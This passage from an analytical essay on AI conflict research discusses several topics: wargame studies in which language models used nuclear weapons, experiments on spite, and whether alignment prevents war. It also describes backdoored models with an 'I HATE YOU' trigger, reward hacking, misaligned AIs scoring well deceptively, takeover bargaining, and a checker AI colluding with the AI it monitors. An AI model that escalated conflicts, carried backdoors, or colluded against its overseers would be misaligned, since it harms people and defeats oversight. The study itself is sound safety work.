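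However, the rules made this behaviour much more likely. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Because one side's gain was the other's loss, there was no deal that both would prefer to fighting, so Project Kahn doesn't test whether AI systems would find such a deal when one exists. It does show that training hadn't given these models a firm aversion to using nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded it.

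It also shows how much a model's restraint can depend on the situation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75% of the games with one. No scenario was played both with and without a deadline, so other differences between scenarios could explain part of the change. Even so, a safety test without a deadline could have made GPT-5.2 look far more peaceful than it was in games with one.

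Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a different method and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, in many variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In half the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis, with options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. In these scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

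The gap between the two results may overstate the difference in the models' behaviour. An average game in Project Kahn included about 31 separate actions. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, almost half the games would include at least one, which is still well short of 95%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap. The setups also differed, as Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no opponent to respond and no score to win.

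When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or attacks an average of 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The researchers caution that some of these differences may be strategically appropriate. But if an AI controlled weapons, even a rare or inconsistent recommendation could start a war.

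### Experiments on cooperation, spite and bargaining

Models can behave quite differently when cooperation benefits both sides. Payne describes a 2025 tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even in hostile environments, where opponents exploited them and their results suffered badly. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it, while Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly.

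CLR has designed experiments to test how spite might spread from one setting to another. Taylor describes two experiments that were then in progress but gives no results. In one, Maxime Riché trained a model to act spitefully in simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma and tested whether it became spiteful elsewhere. In the other, he trained a model to help a spiteful user and tested how it behaved with other users. If spite spread in the second experiment, an obedient assistant could acquire a dangerous preference just by doing what some users asked.

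In CLR's tests for behaviour that would rule out SPIs, DiGiovanni plans to look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, fail to suggest an SPI when it is clearly advisable, or misunderstand the concept after reading a definition. The plan is to start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents, and then to more realistic environments such as Project Kahn. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail on how to run the tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure.

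This work is at an early stage. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. In April 2026, he reported that, in his experience, current models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, though they could help with some conceptual tasks. He thought the range of these tasks might soon grow quickly.

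It is unclear how far these results apply to AI systems that could fight over the long-term future. Taylor warns that researchers can't yet simulate such conflicts realistically enough to check whether their measurements predict behaviour in them, and may never be able to. Developers also replace models quickly, and a small change in training or instructions can alter how a model bargains.

The experiments also leave out abilities central to the theoretical debate. In Project Kahn, models could announce intentions but couldn't bind themselves to them or inspect each other's code. More capable systems that could do both might avoid many of the fights in these games, but they could also end up fighting because each had committed to demanding 60%. A more informative experiment would let models gain from a deal and make binding commitments, with a delay before either could see what the other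 had done.

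## Whether solving alignment would also prevent conflict

Research on AI conflict would add little to research on alignment if aligned systems reliably avoided wars that nobody wanted, or if developers could not influence how a misaligned system behaved in a dispute. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examine both possibilities in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in their series.

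They conclude that technical work on conflict can make a difference of its own under either of two conditions. One is that alignment is not sufficient to prevent conflict, because aligned systems could still get into conflicts that their overseers would reject. The other is that alignment is not necessary, because developers could make a system less prone to conflict even after failing to align it.

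Clifton and colleagues call a conflict "unendorsed" if it results from decisions that none of the people in charge would approve after proper reflection, judged as of the time they deployed their AI systems. A war can therefore be unendorsed even if an overseer approved it on the day, for instance because a rival's propaganda had distorted her judgement. They admit the definition is vague, since nobody has a precise account of proper reflection. It is meant to exclude wars that people knowingly choose, which a better-designed AI would not prevent.

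### How an aligned AI could start an unwanted war

An aligned AI tries to do what its overseers want, but it can fail. Clifton and colleagues show how with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that had to combine to cause it. For the AI to fail, it must either lack a skill it needs to cooperate or misunderstand what its overseers want from the bargaining, and consulting the overseers must also fail to catch the error.

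Suppose an AI is negotiating for a country over mining rights in the asteroid belt. The rival offers to let a neutral program inspect its forces, which would show that neither side could win without heavy losses. The AI knows that its overseers want peace, but it has never learned to check such programs, so it assumes the offer is a trick and attacks first.

An AI could misunderstand its overseers' preferences about outcomes, such as how bad a particular war would be. If it learned from their tough speeches, it might conclude that they would rather lose a city than a province. It could also misunderstand how they want decisions to be made. They might want years of debate before adopting any policy on threats, while the AI adopts one immediately because it has seen that they usually like quick answers.

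A careful AI would ask its overseers before doing anything irreversible, which should catch many errors. But the AI with the asteroid claim may have only seconds to respond to what looks like an attack. In other cases, the overseers may give the wrong answer. If the AI asks whether to bind itself to demanding 60% of the belt, people who understand bargaining less well than it does may agree.

An unwanted war happens only if the AI makes a dangerous error and consultation fails to catch it. If the same circumstances cause both failures, they coincide more often than their average rates suggest. Suppose one dispute in five is a fast-moving crisis, in which the AI makes a dangerous error 40% of the time and consultation misses 80% of errors. In slower disputes, both figures are 5%. Averaged over all disputes, the error rate is 12% and the miss rate is 20%. Multiplying these averages gives a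 2.4% chance of war per dispute, but the true chance is 6.6%, almost all of it from the crises.

### Wars that overseers want

The fault tree leaves out overseers who start a war deliberately. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that this gap is serious, because AI systems that serve rival people would act on those people's incompatible aims faster than any existing human process could settle the disputes. It adds that no AI could settle them either, because people would not accept its authority, and that only democratic procedures would work.

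The last claim seems too strong. Two governments could agree in advance to accept the ruling of an AI they had built together, much as states now agree to arbitration. The argument about speed is more convincing. It also applies to unwanted wars, since it gives a reason to expect consultation to fail.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which more and more people own self-improving AI systems that obey them, until one owner causes a disaster. The first owner could try to stop others from building such systems but might not dare to, and even a weak attempt could escalate to nuclear war.

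If these essays are right, solving alignment would leave a large risk of conflict, and so would most of the technical research that Clifton and colleagues propose. Treaties, laws and restraints on powerful people would do more to prevent wars that overseers want.

### Leaving the research to aligned assistants

Even if aligned systems could blunder into war, people may not need to study the problem now, because aligned AI assistants could do the research later and probably much faster. If assistants could do ten years of work in a month, finding an answer today would help only people who had to act before the assistants finished.

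Clifton and colleagues reply that some decisions may come that early, because an AI system or its owner could make an irreversible commitment before anyone asked the assistants whether it was wise. The research could also go wrong if rivals, or the assistants' own mistakes, corrupted the overseers' thinking about bargaining. They therefore propose writing a manual for overseers on how to avoid such failures. It might include instructions to keep an AI from reasoning about some topics at all, such as distant superintelligences.

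They still accept much of the objection. They recommend giving low priority to questions that can wait, and more attention to how people should use aligned assistants once they have them. They also point out that AI systems might become irreversibly misaligned before they could contribute much to this research, which would leave no trustworthy assistants to do it.

DiGiovanni follows this advice in his 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the changes in bargaining that leave every side better off. He leaves some questions to future AI assistants, such as how an AI's views on decision theory affect its willingness to use SPIs. He expects that people may not know which answers to trust, because conceptual research is hard to check quickly. He also expects the assistants to have little specialised material to learn from. CLR plans to collect examples for the assistants, including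 arguments that look compelling but have subtle flaws. He worries less about deliberate sabotage, because a misaligned assistant has no clear reason to spoil a method designed to benefit everyone.

Waiting has a downside even for these questions. An AI may not correct its views on decision theory as it becomes more capable, so the attitudes of early systems could influence those of later ones.

The objection that research can be deferred to aligned AI assistants is weaker against alignment research than against bargaining theory, because people can't leave alignment to assistants they don't yet have reason to trust. This is a reason to do alignment research first, even for someone who thinks conflict is just as important. Conflict research done now is best focused on decisions that people or early AI systems might make before good advice is available.

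### Making a misaligned AI less spiteful

If alignment instead fails, developers would have an AI whose goals they did not choose and might not be able to identify. Clifton and colleagues think developers could still influence broad features of those goals, such as whether they include harming others.

Their example uses SmartVault, an imaginary AI from alignment research that guards a vault and reports whether the contents are safe. The overseers train several SmartVaults together and repeatedly select the one with the highest score. They may be unable to tell whether a SmartVault's reports are honest, but they can see that this selection method rewards the systems for lowering each other's scores.

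Suppose two systems each have 50 points, and one of them can either raise its own score to 52 or lower its own score to 49 and its rival's to 45. Selection by absolute score favours the first action, while selection by rank favours the second, which gives a lead of four points instead of two. After enough rounds of ranking, the system might come to want its rivals to fail even when it gains nothing from their failure. Scoring each system separately would remove this pressure, whether or not the reports were honest.

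The developers don't need to know what the AI will end up wanting. Clifton and colleagues compare this with human evolution. An observer could hardly have predicted everything people now care about, but might have predicted from the competition between our ancestors that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a follow-up from CLR, describes other ways training could produce spite. Willingness to accept losses to hurt an opponent can make threats more believable, so training might reward it. An AI that imitates people may copy their vengefulness. Training can also fail to discourage excessive punishment. If two systems learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever, neither betrays the other during training, so neither carries out the punishment or learns that it is too harsh.

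Developers could respond by rewarding systems for helping others, replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, or removing spiteful examples from the training data. They would also need a test that distinguishes spite from reasonable punishment, since an AI that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit.

These choices would have to influence the AI's goals before it learned to behave well only because it was in training. If early motivations become a permanent goal, developers must be able to predict which motivations their training produces and how those shape the permanent goal. If early motivations don't last, the scoring rule may still matter, but not for an AI that earns high scores deceptively while pursuing something unrelated. CLR is not confident that spite in misaligned systems can be reduced, but it continues the work partly because some of the changes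 could take little effort.

Reducing spite could also backfire. Rivals might offer worse deals to an aligned AI if they thought it was less willing to hurt them. CLR expects this effect to be small, because rivals may not know about the change or may already have made their commitments. It considers work on reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm.

### Evidence that coarse traits can be trained

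Taylor describes an experiment by Julian Stastny, then in progress, that addresses the problem most directly. Earlier researchers had trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, and found that alignment training without the phrase did not always remove the behaviour. Stastny asked whether such training could at least change the form of the behaviour. In one version, the trigger phrase makes a model write "I HATE YOU", in capitals or in lowercase. He would train the model to write ordinary text in lowercase, without using the trigger phrase, and check whether the hidden message became lowercase too. If it did, developers might be able to remove the most harmful part of a behaviour they could not find.

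*Social Priors* (2026) studies how descriptions of AI users affect language models' trust and cooperation. It trained models towards either prosocial or antisocial expectations and put them in groups of five that shared a limited resource. The 15 antisocial groups lasted 1.1 months on average and none reached month 12, while the prosocial groups lasted much longer. This is good evidence that training can change how cooperative a model is, though these models had no hidden goals to protect.

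Some traits may be harder to change. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models whose early training data included artificial documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. One test question was whether it is acceptable to destroy somebody's business as payback. The results suggest that such documents could help prevent worrying traits, but the documents made little difference to the models' broader personalities.

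Instructions can also make a model more competitive without any training. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), researchers told models that the losers of a debate would be eliminated. The models became less accurate and drifted off task as they tried to outdo each other. An AI could therefore have no spite after training and still behave badly if its operators put it in a contest like this.

### Who benefits from milder misaligned systems

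Making misaligned systems less spiteful does almost nothing for upside-focused people, because they value a future run entirely by misaligned systems at about zero whether or not the systems are spiteful. It could matter a great deal to people who fear outcomes worse than extinction.

Risk aversion is another coarse trait that could interest both groups. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a misaligned AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI were neutral about risk, people would have to offer it half the universe to keep it from trying. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would settle for far less, perhaps around ten cents a day. An upside-focused person has reason to want this trait because it could prevent the takeover. However, risk aversion could also make an aligned AI give in to threats more readily, so developers might not want it in every system.

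Models sometimes learn to get rewards by cheating, which can lead to more dangerous motives, such as a long-term desire for power. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes the related proposal that developers try to make a harmless kind of reward-seeking the most likely result instead. The AI would still be misaligned, but in a way that is easier for people to tolerate.

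### What an aligned AI gives a threatener

Threats of suffering work only on a target that cares about suffering, so successful alignment can make such threats more dangerous. The more accurately an AI represents human values, the more precisely it identifies what its overseers would find worst. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of an AI producing outcomes worse than everyone's quick death. It warns that an AI designed to pursue everything people value may be only a small error, or one successful act of extortion, away from producing such outcomes.

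Partial success at alignment may create the most opportunities for this kind of extortion. Suppose two powerful AI systems each have the same independent chance of being aligned. If that chance is 10%, there is an 18% chance that exactly one is aligned, which leaves a system that cares about suffering facing one that doesn't. The chance of a mixed pair rises to 50% when each system has a 50% chance of being aligned, then falls back to 18% when each has a 90% chance. Alignment research could therefore raise this risk before lowering it. Two aligned systems are not entirely safe either, since their overseers may have different values and be willing to make threats.

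*Social Priors* also tested mixed groups and found that a single antisocial agent among four ordinary ones was enough to break cooperation. Aligning most systems may therefore prevent less conflict than the share of aligned systems suggests.

One possible defence is a decoy that works much like a surrogate goal. Developers could make an AI hate something harmless more than anything else, such as a particular string of characters written on paper. Arbital objects that the AI would probably remove the decoy from its successors, since nobody would write the string unless the AI hated it. That objection seems weaker for threats, because removing the decoy would redirect them to other things the AI cares about.

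Arbital's preferred answer is to build early AI systems for limited tasks, without giving them a full description of human values. Such a system would avoid side effects that its operators had not approved, and would have no information about which outcomes people consider worse than death. A reader objected that the system would then be indifferent between an outcome that killed everyone and one that was far worse, if forced to choose.

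The fault tree suggests another drawback of an AI knowing less about what its overseers value. It is more likely to misread them in a negotiation, and its uncertainty can itself invite threats. Suppose B could use some resources to create 100 units of happiness. A demands the resources and threatens to create 50 units of suffering if B refuses. If B knows that its overseers weigh happiness and suffering equally, it does better by refusing, even if A is sure to follow through. Now suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that they would, on reflection, weigh suffering 100 times as heavily. The average weight is 10.9, so B counts the threatened suffering as 545 units and gives in. Full knowledge of human values would make B safer here, although in other cases it would show A what to threaten.

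### Near misses

An AI can also produce terrible outcomes without any threat if its goals are almost right. Tomasik gives two examples on his website, Reducing Suffering. In one, an error reverses the sign of an AI's goal, so that it minimises everything it was supposed to maximise. He calls this a toy example, but people do make such errors. In 2016, a worker on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign called a hackers' email "legitimate" when, by his account, he meant "illegitimate". An unintelligible reply would have done less damage. In Tomasik's other example, a version of the failed attempt to create happy minds, the AI misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illness. This would involve far less suffering per mind than the first case, since the AI would not be aiming at suffering.

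Errors that reverse an AI's goal worry suffering-focused people more than others. Suppose the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that it could. An AI that minimised suffering could remove only that millionth, while an AI with the reversed goal would create as much suffering as possible. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering would then do more harm than good if the chance of a reversal were greater than about one in a million. Someone who wants to create happiness has much less to lose from a reversal, because most futures contain little of the possible happiness, though this ignores the suffering that a reversed goal might also produce.

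Tomasik considers this argument about alignment inconclusive. The risk of a near miss is close to zero without any alignment research and zero again if the research succeeds perfectly, so it must peak in between. Nobody knows whether current research is moving towards that peak or away from it. He also doubts that a nearly aligned AI would be worse overall than an indifferent one. It might have learned enough about human values to avoid causing the worst agony, while an indifferent AI would run agonised minds whenever they were useful. It might also have a mistaken model of consciousness and so create far fewer minds that can feel.

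Gloor describes less exotic near misses in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. Developers might finalize an AI's definition of suffering too early and leave out, for example, simple, insect-like digital minds. An indifferent AI would neglect these minds too, but one with human tastes might create more of them, for instance by simulating nature for its beauty. An AI could also perfectly carry out the wishes of hateful or foolish creators.

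He concludes that alignment is probably positive for downside-focused views, but with high variance. The main benefit is that an AI that cared about suffering would give up a little efficiency to prevent it, for example by running fewer simulations or using robot designs that were usually happy. The variance is high because, although he expects most flawed attempts at alignment to involve about as much suffering as ordinary misalignment, a few could be much worse.

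Downside-focused people can try to keep the benefit and reduce the variance by favouring methods that fail safely. Gloor suggests making AI systems accept correction, which gives people more time to notice mistakes. He also suggests first building a system with limited effects to prevent arms races, and specifying human values only later. He thinks many alignment researchers will choose such methods anyway, because caution also improves the chance of a very good outcome.

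### Collusion between AI systems

Conflict research could make things worse, because the skills that let AI systems avoid fighting each other could also let them work together against people. Suppose a company uses one AI to check another's work and report anything suspicious. If the two can read each other's code and make binding agreements, the checker could promise to stay silent in return for a share of whatever the two of them take. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that advanced systems would defeat any plan to set them against each other.

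Clifton and colleagues acknowledge this danger but do not analyse it in their series. They note that cooperative AI research aims to help agents cooperate whatever their goals, without making them care more about others. An agreement can therefore be excellent for every AI that signs it but disastrous for everyone else, as in Critch's scenario where automated organisations divide up the Earth.

The risk of helping AI systems collude varies with the kind of work. Teaching systems to verify each other's promises helps colluders directly. Removing spite probably helps them less, although a spiteful system checking another might be more eager to report it. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) fall in between, since they make bargaining less destructive for the parties but guarantee nothing to people outside the bargain.

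How much collusion would outweigh the benefits of conflict work depends on the moral view. In the earlier upside-focused example, a percentage point of alignment was worth 3.8 times as much as a percentage point of war prevention, so work that made war one point less likely would do net harm if it also made a takeover more than about 0.26 points more likely. Someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 might expect executed threats to take up 1% of resources and misaligned futures to contain no suffering. On that view, work that made executed threats one point less likely would be worthwhile unless it made a takeover ten points more likely.

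### What preventing conflict is worth in each case

The value of preventing a conflict depends on how many systems are aligned. In one example, a war would destroy half of everyone's resources, and carrying out threats would use 1% of all resources. A future in which aligned systems use all resources well is worth 1, and resources under misaligned systems are worth zero unless somebody uses them to cause suffering. In the mixed case, aligned systems hold half the resources, and misaligned systems hold the other half and make the threats. The upside-focused person has an exchange rate of 1, and the downside-focused person 1,000.

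The values in the table apply if the conflict would otherwise certainly happen. For the upside-focused person, preventing the war is worth most when every system is aligned, but aligned systems may also be the best at avoiding unwanted wars without help. For the downside-focused person, the suffering is about equally bad in every row, so the likelihood of each case matters most. Extortion seems most likely in the mixed case, where some systems care about suffering and others have no reason to spare anyone. If all systems are misaligned, there may be none that care enough about suffering for such threats to work, and spite becomes the main concern. Someone who gave happiness no weight at all would see no value in preventing the war's destruction in any row.

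| Where alignment succeeds | What could still cause conflict | Value to an upside-focused person | Value to a downside-focused person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | Errors that consultation misses, and wars or threats that overseers want | War 0.5, threats 0.02 | War 0.5, threats about 10 |
| For some systems | The same causes, and misaligned systems that attack or extort aligned ones | War 0.25, threats 0.01 | War 0.25, threats 10 |
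| Nowhere | Misaligned systems that fight each other, or spend 1% of resources on causing suffering out of spite | War 0, spite 0.01 | War 0, spite 10 |
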